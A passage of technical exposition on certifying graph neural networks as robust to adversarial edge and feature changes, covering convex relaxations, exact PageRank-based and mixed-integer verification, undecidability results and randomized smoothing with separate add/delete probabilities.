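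Most nodes have no label, and a GCN trained only on labelled nodes tends to be fragile on the others. The researchers therefore apply the same term to unlabelled nodes, using the GCN's own prediction in place of the label and a smaller target, $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$, to keep the GCN from becoming very sure of answers that may be wrong. The table compares ordinary training with this method, using a training budget of $Q=12$. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of nodes with a certificate at $Q=12$, and the next two give the average largest $Q$ that could be certified.

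| Dataset | Certified, ordinary | Certified, robust | Average $Q$, ordinary | Average $Q$, robust | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, ordinary | Accuracy on unlabelled nodes, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 54 | 91 | 16.4 | 35.6 | 83 | 83 |
| CiteSeer | 17 | 76 | 6.8 | 18.5 | 67 | 68 |
| PubMed | 15 | 63 | 5.8 | 47.6 | 86 | 86 |

On CiteSeer, two thirds of the nodes were provably fragile before training and 76% were provably robust afterwards, so at least 43% of all nodes changed from provably fragile to provably robust. The increase in provably robust nodes therefore cannot be explained mainly by the GCN becoming easier to certify.

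The gain came with little loss of accuracy, though on PubMed the accuracy on labelled nodes fell from 99% to 90%. Raising the training budget from 12 to 48 on CiteSeer lowered accuracy from 99% to 87% on labelled nodes and from 68% to 66% on unlabelled nodes. Some of the new certificates are for wrong predictions. On Cora-ML, the robustly trained GCN classifies about 85% of all nodes correctly, labelled and unlabelled, and 91% have a certificate, so at least 6% of the nodes have a certified wrong prediction.

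### When the attacker changes edges

With fixed edges, each GCN layer multiplies unknown values by known message weights. If the attacker changes edges, the message weights are unknown too. Write $\hat{A}_{tu}$ for the message weight between nodes $t$ and $u$, and $x_w$ for the features of node $w$. A two-layer GCN computes

$$\sum_u \hat{A}_{tu}\,\max\Big(0,\ \sum_w \hat{A}_{uw}\,x_w W^{(1)}\Big)W^{(2)}.$$

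The inner sum is easy to handle because the features are known, which makes it linear in $\hat{A}$. The outer sum multiplies one unknown, $\hat{A}_{tu}$, by another, the hidden value of node $u$, which also depends on $\hat{A}$. This product is bilinear, meaning linear in each factor when the other is fixed, and it isn't convex. For example, let a weight $a$ range from 0 to 1 and a hidden value $h$ from 0 to 3. The product $ah$ is 0 at both $(a,h)=(0,3)$ and $(1,0)$, but 0.75 halfway between them. A solver that only takes downhill steps may therefore stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

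Degree normalisation adds a second difficulty, because deleting an edge at a node raises the weights of its remaining edges, and the weights are not a convex function of the 0s and 1s in the adjacency matrix. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, avoid this by optimising over the message weights directly. They bound the weights that an attacker can produce within the budget and add these bounds as constraints. For an edge between nodes of degree 5 and 3, the weight is initially $1/\sqrt{6\cdot 4}\approx 0.20$. If the attacker may delete two edges at each node, the weight becomes 0 if they delete this edge, and at most $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 2}\approx 0.35$ if they delete others instead. The relaxed problem allows every value from 0 to 0.35, although real graphs produce only a few of them. Similar constraints apply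 to each row of the matrix of message weights and to the whole matrix.

A standard linear relaxation replaces each product with a new variable and encloses it between planes. In the example with $a$ up to 1 and $h$ up to 3, the planes allow any value from 0 to 1.5 at the midpoint, where the true product is 0.75. Branch-and-bound methods tighten the relaxation by splitting the range. If the solver treats $a\le 0.5$ and $a\ge 0.5$ as separate problems, the planes touch the true product at $a=0.5$, and the widest gap in each problem is half as large as before. Each problem is still a linear program, and the smaller of their two lower bounds holds for the whole problem. With further splitting, the bound rises towards the true minimum of the bilinear problem.

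Finding that minimum exactly may take infinitely many steps, but the certificate depends only on its sign. The 2020 method stops when the lower bound rises above zero, which proves robustness, or when the value of the best solution found so far falls below zero. In the second case the node remains undecided, because the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs and the relaxed message weights allow solutions that don't correspond to any real graph. On Cora-ML, about 80% of the runs ended within 50 steps.

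The method allows only edge deletions, removing at most $q$ edges at each node and $Q$ edges overall from the observed graph. The certificate therefore covers attackers who have already inserted edges within these limits and deleted none, but it does not cover edges added later. The restriction also keeps the problem small, because deletions can only shrink the receptive field, whereas additions would require a variable for every absent edge that could bring in a new node.

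With this branch-and-bound scheme, Zügner and Günnemann certified up to twice as many nodes as with the standard linear relaxation. They tested local and global budgets of (1, 1), (3, 5) and (5, 10) on Cora-ML, and reported that a single edge change can alter the predicted class of up to 11% of the nodes. Adversarial training, in which the GCN learns from attacked graphs, did not improve provable robustness. Only their earlier training method for feature changes helped consistently on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, perhaps because it enforces a safety margin at every node, which also helps predictions withstand a missing edge. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later attributed the poor results of adversarial training against edge changes to theoretical and practical limitations, which they aimed to remove.

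### Classifying whole graphs

Edge additions are easier to include when the GCN has only one message-passing step. *Certified Robustness of Graph Convolution Networks for Graph Classification under Topological Attacks* (Jin, Shi and colleagues, 2020) certifies such a model for graph classification against attackers who can both add and delete edges. Each node averages its own and its neighbours' features, a hidden layer transforms the averages, and the model pools all nodes into one vector that determines the class. With a single step, message weights never multiply hidden values that depend on other message weights, so the bilinear problem does not arise.

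The averaging still makes the effects of edges depend on each other. Suppose an isolated node has the value 1 and the attacker links it to nodes with the value $-1$. The average falls to 0 after the first edge, $-1/3$ after the second and $-1/2$ after the third, so each edge does less damage than the one before. However, each node contributes separately to the class score, and its contribution depends only on its own row of the adjacency matrix. If the rows were independent, as in a directed graph, a program could find the exact worst case by computing the worst damage at each node for every number of changes up to the local budget, then dividing the global budget optimally among the nodes.

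In an undirected graph, $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ have to change together, which ties the rows to one another, and no exact method with a manageable running time is available. Jin and colleagues instead drop the symmetry requirement and add to the objective each difference $A_{ij} - A_{ji}$ times a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. These terms are zero for symmetric matrices, so the minimum over all matrices, symmetric or not, is a valid lower bound for undirected graphs whatever the multipliers are. The method adjusts the multipliers to raise this bound.

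For ReLU units, finding the worst damage at each node means trying every combination of neighbours, which soon takes a lot of computation. Jin and colleagues relax some units with the triangle relaxation and replace each node's contribution with its convex envelope, the highest convex function that never exceeds it. They keep the ReLU itself wherever the attacker wants a low output, since it is already convex there.

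They tested the method on Enzymes, a set of 600 protein graphs in six classes with a median of 32 nodes. With linear activation, where hidden units pass on their input unchanged, the certificate and a matching attack showed almost every graph to be either robust or vulnerable. With ReLU units, fewer than 20% of graphs were left undecided. Adding a robustness term to the training loss, as for node classification, considerably increased the number of certified graphs. Certification with ReLU units took about one second per graph and class, and 28 seconds on a dataset with a median of 284 nodes.

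The local budgets in these tests favour the defender. The attacker may add or remove at most $\max(0,\, d_v - d_{\max} + s)$ edges at a node $v$ of degree $d_v$, where $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. If $d_{\max}=6$ and $s=3$, the attacker may change three edges at a node of degree 6, two at degree 5, one at degree 4 and none at lower degrees. About 60% of the nodes had a positive budget at $s=3$. The attacker cannot change edges at the other nodes, which have the fewest neighbours, so the results don't show how the model responds to a false edge where the average over neighbours is easiest to shift.

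### Depth, budget and new architectures

All three certificates apply to the deployed GCN itself. They involve no sampling, so they hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors. Randomized smoothing works for any architecture, but it certifies a smoothed version of the model, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

Convex relaxations certify the deployed model itself, but they become looser as the network gets deeper. Beyond the first hidden layer, the feature certificate computes each unit's input range from the ranges of the units before it, as if these could all reach their extremes at once. Suppose two hidden units always have the same output, somewhere between 0 and 3, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. Its input is always 0, but the computed range is $[-3,3]$. With wider ranges, more units are relaxed to triangles and the triangles are taller,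 and each further layer starts from the wider ranges. Zügner and Günnemann's feature experiments and those of Jin and colleagues used a single hidden layer, so their small undecided shares are weak evidence about deeper networks. Jin and colleagues argue that the loosening with depth matters less for GCNs than for other networks, since GCNs usually gain nothing from more than two hidden layers.

A larger budget has a similar effect. If the attacker's reach at the example unit doubles from 2 to 4, the input range grows from $[-1,3]$ to $[-3,5]$, and the triangle's largest error becomes 2.5 times as large, rising from 0.75 to 1.875. When the attacker changes edges, a larger budget also widens the range of every message weight, which loosens the bounds on the products of weights and hidden values.

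Günnemann (2022), in the survey chapter *Graph Neural Networks: Adversarial Robustness*, considers the main limitation to be that the derivations are specific to each model, and expects that any new GNN will probably need its own. For instance, the range of message weights in the edge certificate depends on the GCN's degree formula. A GAT computes its weights with a learned function of both nodes' features, so it would need new ranges and a new relaxation. According to *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), existing guarantees still did not support some common ways of combining neighbours' values. For the PageRank-related models of Bojchevski and Günnemann, a separate derivation gives the exact worst-case margin instead of a relaxed bound when the attacker has only local budgets.

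## Exact certificates and how hard they are to compute

The exact certificate of Bojchevski and Günnemann relies on a model that processes node features and edges separately. A small ReLU network turns each node's own features into one logit per class, and the model then averages these logits over the graph with weights that depend only on the edges. An attacker who changes edges can alter only the weights, so the search for the worst graph becomes a well-studied kind of planning problem.

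### Steering a random walk

The weights come from personalized PageRank, which describes a walker who starts at the target node $t$. At each step the walker follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The score $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$. If $H_{u,c}$ is the logit that the neural network computes for node $u$ and class $c$, the margin of the predicted class $y$ over a rival $c$ is

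$$m_t(y,c)=\sum_u \pi_t(u)\,(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}).$$

The margin between classes $y$ and $c$ is linear in the PageRank scores, so each node has a fixed reward $r_u = H_{u,c}-H_{u,y}$, which is positive if the node's own features favour the rival class $c$. The attacker wants to arrange the edges so that the random walker collects as much reward as possible.

Such a task is a Markov decision process, in which a decision at each state sets the probabilities of the next state. Here the states are the nodes, and the decision at a node is which of its fragile edges to include. The attacker can only delete edges if just the existing ones are fragile, and can only add edges if just the absent ones are. A node with ten fragile edges has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible decisions, and a node that the attacker may link to any other paper in Cora-ML has $2^{2{,}809}$ before any budget applies.

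Policy iteration finds the best decisions without listing them. It first solves a sparse system of linear equations for the value $x_v$ of every node, the total reward that a walker starting at $v$ expects to collect before the first jump:

$$x_v = r_v + \alpha\, \mu_v,$$

where $\mu_v$ is the average value of the nodes to which $v$ currently links. Adding an edge from $v$ to $j$ has a gain of $x_j-\mu_v$, and deleting one has a gain of $\mu_v-x_j$. At each node, the algorithm goes back to the original edges and makes the changes with the largest positive gains, up to the local budget $b_v$. It then recomputes the values and repeats until the edges stop changing.

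Suppose $v$ links to two nodes with values $-1$ and $-3$, so $\mu_v=-2$, and a third node, not linked to $v$, has value 4. Adding an edge to that node has a gain of 6, and deleting the edge to the node with value $-3$ has a gain of 1. With a budget of one change, the algorithm adds the edge, which raises the average to 0. With a budget of two, it makes both changes, which raises the average to 1.5.

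The procedure is exact because it stops only at the best graph. The average value of $v$'s current neighbours is $\mu_v$, so their differences from $\mu_v$ sum to zero. If the differences for another allowed neighbourhood have a positive sum, its average is higher than $\mu_v$, and switching to it raises the value of $v$ without lowering any other node's value. If no node has such a neighbourhood, no graph within the local budgets gives any node a higher value. This holds because a local budget limits each node separately, so a change at one node never restricts the changes allowed at another.

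The final graph thus maximises the values of all nodes at once. The worst-case margin of node $t$ is $-(1-\alpha)\,x_t$, so one run of policy iteration gives the worst-case margins of all nodes for one pair of classes. Cora-ML has seven classes and needs at most $7\times 7=49$ runs. Convex relaxations of GCNs treat each node and rival class separately, so they need $2{,}810\times 6=16{,}860$ minimisations for the same 2,810 nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann report that policy iteration takes a few seconds even on graphs with more than 10,000 nodes.

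The certificate is exact for directed edges, where the attacker can change the link from $i$ to $j$ without changing the link from $j$ to $i$. If every change must affect both directions, the attacker's decisions at $i$ and $j$ depend on each other. The certificate is then still valid, but it may fail to certify nodes that are robust.

### Why a global budget makes the problem hard

With a global budget, each change at one node leaves the attacker fewer changes to make elsewhere. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the problem then includes an older one, link building, as a special case. Link building is the problem of choosing the $k$ pages whose links to a given page would raise its PageRank the most. In the special case, that page has a reward of 1 and all others 0, only the links to it are fragile, each node is allowed one change, and the global budget is $k$. The random walk in link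 building starts at a random page, whereas a certificate's walk starts at the target node. Making the target a new node with a fixed edge to every page removes this difference, because the walk's first step from it leads to a random page.

Link building is NP-hard. It is also W[1]-hard, so a small budget probably does not make it easy. Trying all sets of $k$ links takes time that grows roughly like $n^k$ on a graph with $n$ nodes. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can reduce this to a fixed polynomial in $n$ times a factor that depends only on $k$, and no algorithm can get within any chosen relative error $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

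Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore compute a lower bound on the margin. They write the walker's movements as a linear program, in which $x_i$ is how often the walker visits node $i$. Each of the $d_i$ fixed and fragile edges at the node carries the same traffic, $x_i/d_i$, and traffic over a switched-off edge returns to $i$. The total traffic over a node's changed edges is thus their number times $x_i/d_i$, so the local budgets remain linear constraints. A global budget limits the total number of changes across nodes with different traffic, so its constraint contains products of variables and makes the problem non-convex.

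The relaxation replaces the unknown number of visits with a fixed upper bound $\bar{x}_i$. If $x_{ij}$ is the traffic on a changed edge, the global budget becomes

$$\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{changed}} \frac{d_i\,x_{ij}}{\bar{x}_i} \le B.$$

Since $x_{ij}=x_i/d_i$, a changed edge counts as $x_i/\bar{x}_i$ instead of 1. If the walker visits a node half as often as its upper bound allows, two changes there use only one unit of the budget. This undercounting makes the resulting bound loose, so the upper bounds on visits need to be small. Running policy iteration once for each node, with a reward of 1 at that node and 0 elsewhere, gives these upper bounds.

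The global constraint can only reduce the attacker's options, so the relaxed method certifies at least every node that is robust under the local budgets alone. However, the best use of a shared budget depends on the target, and each pair of target node and rival class needs its own linear program. The researchers therefore tested the method on 150 random nodes instead of the whole graph. If the bound is negative, they test the relaxed solution on the real graph, as Zügner and Günnemann do for feature changes.

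### Certified nodes under the PageRank certificate

The experiments used local budgets of $\max(0,\,d_v-11+s)$, where $d_v$ is the degree of node $v$ and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. At $s=6$, the attacker cannot change any edges at nodes with five or fewer neighbours. At $s=10$, the budget is one less than the degree. The share of certified nodes fell as $s$ grew, and it was much higher when the attacker could only delete edges than when it could also add them. Because the method is exact, the decline is due entirely to the model's weakness.

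Two features of this set-up favour the defender. First, the attacker has little or no budget at nodes with few neighbours. Bojchevski and Günnemann justify this by the earlier finding that well-connected nodes are more robust, but it means their results cannot show how robustness depends on degree. Second, they fix the edges of a spanning tree, which keeps the graph connected. This protects 2,809 of the 7,981 edges in Cora-ML, about a third of the citations, including the only citation of every paper that has just one.

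The researchers examined neighbourhood purity instead of degree. Purity is the share of nodes within two hops that have the same class as the node itself, and nodes in purer neighbourhoods had larger worst-case margins. Lowering $\alpha$ keeps the walker closer to the target node and greatly increased the number of certified nodes, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5%. At $\alpha=0$ the walker never leaves the target, so the model is a baseline that uses only node features.

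The certificate also makes robust training simple. The worst-case margin is linear in the logits, so its gradient with respect to them consists of the PageRank scores on the worst graph, which policy iteration has already found. Training against deletions at $s=10$ increased the percentage of nodes certified at that strength by around 13%. On CiteSeer, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false assignments, rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss function.

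The same proof covers label propagation, with the known labels in place of the network's logits. Label propagation was less robust than the PageRank model, which also uses the features.

### Mixed-integer programs for message passing

Most GNNs alternate message passing with ReLU units, and exact verification requires a search. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formulates this search as a mixed-integer program, in which the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. The paper applies the method to GraphSAGE, a GNN in which each node sums weighted values from its neighbours without the GCN's degree normalisation.

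A variable $a$ is 1 if an edge is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose the hidden value $h$ at the other end of the edge lies between $L$ and $U$. The message $m=ah$ then satisfies

$$La\le m\le Ua,\qquad h-U(1-a)\le m\le h-L(1-a).$$

If $a=0$, the first pair of inequalities forces $m$ to be 0, and if $a=1$, the second pair forces it to equal $h$. The convex relaxation of the GCN bounds the product with the same inequalities, which are loose only when $a$ is a fraction. A second set of binary variables switches the ReLU units on or off. Every solution therefore corresponds to a real graph, so the program's minimum is the true worst-case margin.

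The solver uses branch and bound, repeatedly splitting the problem into one case with a particular edge and one without it, until it determines the sign of the margin. A graph remains undecided only if the solver reaches its time limit.

The solver's speed depends largely on how narrow the ranges $[L,U]$ are. For example, a node in a protein graph might have 32 other nodes that could each contribute anything from $-1$ to 1. If all of them could become neighbours, their sum would range from $-32$ to 32. But if the node has four neighbours and the attacker can change only two of its edges, it can have at most six neighbours, and the range shrinks to $[-6,6]$. Hojny and colleagues call this static bounds tightening. An aggressive version recomputes the ranges during the search, after the solver has decided on some edges and used part of the budget.

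For graph classification, they allowed edge additions and deletions and tested a three-layer network on Enzymes, whose graphs have 32.6 nodes on average. The global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of the number of edges, and 10% is about a dozen changes in an average graph. The local budgets followed Jin and colleagues' formula, which allows more changes at nodes with higher degree and at higher attack strength $s$. At $s=2$, the attacker can add or delete an edge only if both its endpoints have the highest degree in the graph or one less. The table combines the results for all ten global budgets, and each problem had a two-hour time limit. SCIP is an open-source solver, and Gurobi is a commercial one.

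| Local strength $s$ | Proved robust (%) | Decided by SCIP, basic ranges (%) | Decided by SCIP, static tightening (%) | Decided by Gurobi, static tightening (%) | Average time, Gurobi with static tightening (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 94 | 99 | 99.7 | 75 |
| 3 | 27 | 71 | 85 | 94 | 738 |
| 4 | 10 | 51 | 68 | 90 | 1,373 |

Raising the local strength from 2 to 3 multiplied the average time by ten. Computing tighter ranges does not always save time overall. On 44 robust problems, the researchers computed even tighter ranges by solving a linear program for every variable. This took about 6,045 seconds per problem but reduced the average solving time only from 336 to 332 seconds.

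The first column of percentages overstates how many Enzymes graphs are robust, because Hojny and colleagues tested each graph against only one of its five rival classes. MUTAG, a set of small molecular graphs, has only two classes, so testing one rival is enough for a full certificate. On MUTAG, SCIP with static tightening solved all 1,589 problems at $s=2$ and proved only 44 robust. The network was fragile even though the attacker could change edges only among the best-connected nodes.

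Solvers work with rounded numbers, so a mathematically exact formulation can still give a wrong answer. Gurobi reported some problems as having no solution although SCIP had found one. After a small adjustment to avoid this bug, Gurobi often returned solutions that violated the constraints. The researchers excluded all problems with inconsistent results, which removed 291 of 1,880 on MUTAG at $s=2$.

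For node classification, Hojny and colleagues let the attacker only delete edges, as Zügner and Günnemann did. The attacker could delete up to ten edges overall and five at each node. SCIP solved the problem for every node of Cora and CiteSeer, in about a tenth of a second per node, and proved 82% of Cora's nodes and 88% of CiteSeer's robust against one rival class. These graphs average fewer than 2.5 directed edges per node, so the attacker could usually delete every edge at the target. Many of the certified predictions therefore hold even if the node loses all its neighbours. Hojny and colleagues consider the problem with added edges too large to solve on such graphs.

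Their encoding assumes that each node sums its neighbours' messages. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* extends exact verification to networks that take the mean or maximum of those messages. Its solver adds constraints step by step and supports changes to both edges and features.

### Reachability analysis on a fixed graph

Another group of verifiers computes a set guaranteed to contain every output the model can produce. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models of power grids. Nodes are buses (connection points), edges are transmission lines, and each line has numerical features such as its conductance. The method describes all possible feature values as a centre plus bounded shifts in several directions. Linear operations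 transform such a set exactly, but ReLU units whose input can have either sign need a linear relaxation. The method is therefore sound but not exact, and its result can be inconclusive.

The tests used grids of 24, 39 and 118 buses and tried to prove that every predicted voltage stays within its safe range. With changes of up to 1% in the power values at the buses, the method verified 82.7%, 71.7% and 76.8% of the predictions, respectively, in 5 to 19 seconds per grid. A related task on the largest grid took 84 seconds. Allowing the line features to change by 1% as well lowered the verified share by at most 0.2 percentage points. With larger changes on the smallest grid, the verified share fell to 54.5% at 2% and 2.2% at 5%. For nearly all the other predictions at 5%, the method could prove neither that they were safe nor that they were unsafe.

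The graph stays fixed in these tests, so the guarantees do not cover an attacker who adds or removes a line. Setting a line's features to zero does not remove it, because the model still adds the neighbouring bus's values to the message. According to Tumlin and colleagues, CORA, an earlier reachability tool unrelated to the citation graph, supports some structural changes for GCNs. On the Enzymes graphs with small feature changes, their method verified 45 of 81 graphs and CORA verified 37, but their method took 8 seconds per graph and CORA took 0.16.

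### What no algorithm can decide

All these methods start from a given graph and a limited budget. One might instead want a guarantee for every possible input, for example that a classifier never labels a molecule of a certain kind as harmless. *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every graph classifier, whether such a guarantee holds if the input graphs may have any size, sufficiently many edges per node and sufficiently expressive features.

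Their proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. The problem is to decide, given pairs of words such as (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb), whether there is a sequence of pairs whose first words spell the same text as its second words. Here the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 works, since both texts are aabbaaabb. A solution can be arbitrarily long. Sälzer and Lange represent each solution as a graph, with one chain of nodes for each of the two texts and edges that mark where the words begin. They construct a GNN that outputs 0 exactly when its input is a correct graph of this kind. An algorithm that decided whether any graph makes this GNN output 0 would also solve Post's problem.

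For node classifiers, by contrast, verification is decidable if node degree is limited. The output of a $k$-layer network at a node depends only on nodes within $k$ hops, and it stays the same if the graph is replaced by a tree that repeats nodes the network reaches by several routes. If no node has more than six neighbours, a tree with at most $1+6+30=37$ nodes is enough for a two-layer network. There are only finitely many such trees, and on each one the GNN becomes an ordinary feed-forward network, for which verification is decidable. This argument covers all graphs within the degree limit, not just those close to a given one, but Sälzer and Lange call the algorithm naive. For some input restrictions between these two cases, nobody knows whether verification is decidable.

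The impossibility result does not affect certificates against a limited number of edge changes. Only finitely many graphs lie within the budget, so an exhaustive check would always finish eventually, and the only obstacle is time. Undecidability becomes relevant when the threat model sets no limit on the graph's size, for instance if an attacker may add any number of new nodes before a classifier labels the whole graph. Capping the number of nodes makes the problem decidable again, but an exact answer may still require too much computation.

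## Randomized smoothing with separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges

Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so unlike convex relaxations and exact solvers, it does not need a separate derivation for each architecture. It runs the network on randomly altered copies of the graph, takes a majority vote over the predictions, and computes the certificate from the size of the majority.

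### A vote over random graphs

Smoothing came to graphs from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add normally distributed noise to every pixel and classify the noisy image with an ordinary network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose under this noise. If that class has probability $p_A>0.5$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed prediction stays the same under any change to the image with Euclidean length less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.9$, this radius is 0.64. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

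An edge is either present or absent, so adding 0.3 to it has no meaning. The noise for graphs flips entries of the adjacency matrix instead, inserting some absent edges and deleting some present ones. Write $\phi(G)$ for the random graph that results. For a node $v$, the smoothed classifier is

$$g_v(G)=\arg\max_c \ \Pr\big(f_v(\phi(G))=c\big),$$

where $f$ is any GNN. The probability on the right is the vote share of class $c$.

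Suppose an attacker turns $G$ into $G'$. Randomizing either graph can usually produce the same random graph $z$, though with different probabilities, and the GNN's prediction on $z$ is the same either way. The vote can therefore change only because some random graphs become more likely and others less likely. The noise probabilities determine how much these probabilities change, so a large enough majority on $G$ guarantees a majority on $G'$.

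### The worst base classifier consistent with the vote

The certificate replaces the actual GNN with the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. If class $y$ has vote share $p$ on $G$, its share on $G'$ is at least

$$\rho(p)=\min_{h:\ \Pr(h(\phi(G))=y)=p}\ \Pr\big(h(\phi(G'))=y\big),$$

where $h$ ranges over all functions from graphs to classes, including the GNN itself. If $\rho(p)>0.5$, class $y$ still wins on $G'$.

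Someone building the worst $h$ by hand would have to answer $y$ on a set of graphs that together have probability $p$ under $G$, and would want this set to be as improbable as possible under $G'$. The best graphs to choose are those with the highest likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{\Pr(\phi(G)=z)}{\Pr(\phi(G')=z)}.$$

Graphs with the same ratio are interchangeable, so they form a region. Let region $i$ have probability $r_i$ under $G$ and $\tilde r_i$ under $G'$, and let $h_i$ be the fraction of it on which $h$ answers $y$. The search over all classifiers then becomes a small linear program:

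$$\min_{h}\ \sum_i h_i\,\tilde r_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i h_i\,r_i=p,\qquad 0\le h_i\le 1.$$

A greedy algorithm solves this problem exactly. It sets $h_i=1$ for the regions in decreasing order of their ratio until their total probability under $G$ reaches $p$, using a fractional $h_i$ for the last region. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

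*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) sets out this argument for general noise distributions. It also measures how much assuming the worst classifier weakens the guarantee. On MNIST handwritten digits, reduced to black and white pixels, the certificate guaranteed an accuracy of 92.1% against one changed pixel and 77.4% against two. Trying every possible change showed that the same smoothed network's true accuracy was 95.4% and 92.6%. The bound is nearly exact for one change but far too low for two, because the worst classifier has little in common with a trained network.

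### One flip probability for every pair of nodes

Lee and colleagues used noise that changes every entry of the input with the same probability. For binary data, adding normal noise and rounding each entry to 0 or 1 also flips entries at random, but the certificate derived directly for flips is always at least as strong as the one based on normal noise. For the same smoothed network on MNIST, the average radius was 3.46 pixels with the direct certificate and 1.80 with the one based on normal noise.

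*Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) then applied the same scheme to graphs. It certifies community detection, which divides a graph into densely connected groups. The base function returns 1 if the algorithm puts a chosen set of nodes into one community and 0 otherwise. A certificate for the answer 1 means the attacker cannot split the set, and a certificate for 0 means the attacker cannot merge it into one community. Wang and colleagues used the same noise for GNNs that classify nodes or whole graphs.

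A single flip probability works poorly for a graph in which nearly all pairs of nodes are unconnected. At a probability of 0.01, the noise deletes only 1% of the existing edges in Cora-ML but adds about 39,000 new ones. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that this gives each node about 28 random neighbours, while the average node has only about 6 real ones. Lowering the probability to 0.001 cuts the number of random neighbours to 2.8, but a certificate for a single edge change then requires a vote share above 0.9995.

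Wang and colleagues flip 30% of the entries by default and assume that the attacker changes only the target node's own links. Cora has 2,708 nodes with an average degree of 4, so flipping 30% of the target's possible links adds about 810 random neighbours and leaves fewer than three real ones on average. Wang and colleagues also tested a flip probability of 50%, which makes each link equally likely to be present or absent whatever the original graph was. The smoothed GNN can then use only node features, so its certified accuracy was the same at every budget.

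Computing time was another obstacle. Lee and colleagues sort the possible noisy inputs by how many of their entries differ from the original input and how many differ from the altered one. With $d$ entries, this gives up to $(d+1)^2$ regions. Cora-ML has 3.9 million node pairs, so there could be up to about 16 trillion regions, although far fewer are non-empty when the radius is small. For ImageNet, the calculation took about four days for each combination of flip probability and radius, but the results can be reused for all images of that size. Jia and colleagues group the regions by likelihood ratio alone, but each region's probability is still a sum of up to $d$ terms.

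### Separate probabilities and a small number of regions

Bojchevski and colleagues solved both problems in 2020. Their method perturbs each node pair independently, adding an absent edge with probability $p_+$ and deleting an existing one with probability $p_-$, so deletions can be frequent while additions stay rare.

To derive the certificate, we compare the original graph with an altered graph $G'$ that has exactly $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges. The two graphs differ at only $r_a+r_d$ node pairs. The noise acts identically on every other pair, so those factors cancel in the likelihood ratio, leaving only the factors for the changed pairs.

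Consider a pair where the attacker added an edge. A random graph $z$ lacks this edge with probability $1-p_+$ under $G$ and $p_-$ under $G'$, so the pair contributes the ratio $(1-p_+)/p_-$. If $z$ has the edge, the pair contributes $p_+/(1-p_-)$. Where the attacker deleted an edge, the ratio is $(1-p_-)/p_+$ if $z$ has it and $p_-/(1-p_+)$ if not. For both kinds of pair, switching $z$ from agreement with $G$ to agreement with $G'$ multiplies the ratio by the same factor,

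$$\kappa=\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}.$$

The likelihood ratio of $z$ therefore depends only on $q$, the number of changed pairs at which $z$ agrees with $G'$:

$$\eta_q=\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\kappa^{\,q}.$$

Since $q$ runs from 0 to $r_a+r_d$, there are exactly $r_a+r_d+1$ regions, however many nodes the graph has.

If $p_++p_-<1$, then $\kappa<1$ and the ratio falls as $q$ rises, so the greedy algorithm can go through the regions in the order $q=0,1,2,\dots$ without sorting them. If $p_++p_-=1$, as when both probabilities are 50%, the ratio is 1 in every region. Every pair of nodes then has an edge with probability $p_+$ whether or not it had one before, so the noise removes all information about the original edges and the certificate covers any number of edge changes.

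The algorithm also needs each region's probability. Under $G$, a changed pair agrees with $G'$ only if the noise flips it, so $q$ counts the flips among $r_a$ pairs with flip probability $p_+$ and $r_d$ pairs with flip probability $p_-$. Such a count of independent events with unequal probabilities has a Poisson-binomial distribution. Writing $w_+=p_+/(1-p_+)$ and $w_-=p_-/(1-p_-)$, a recursion computes it without listing all combinations of flips:

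$$R(0)=1,\qquad R(q)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}(-1)^{i+1}\left(r_a w_+^{\,i}+r_d w_-^{\,i}\right)R(q-i),$$

$$\Pr(q)=(1-p_+)^{r_a}(1-p_-)^{r_d}\,R(q).$$

Dividing a region's probability under $G$ by $\eta_q$ gives its probability under $G'$.

### Certifying one added edge

If one edge is added and none are deleted, the random graphs fall into two regions, those without the new edge and those with it. In this example, $p_+=0.001$ and $p_-=0.4$.

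| Region | Probability under $G$ | Probability under $G'$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge absent ($q=0$) | 0.999 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Edge present ($q=1$) | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1/600 |

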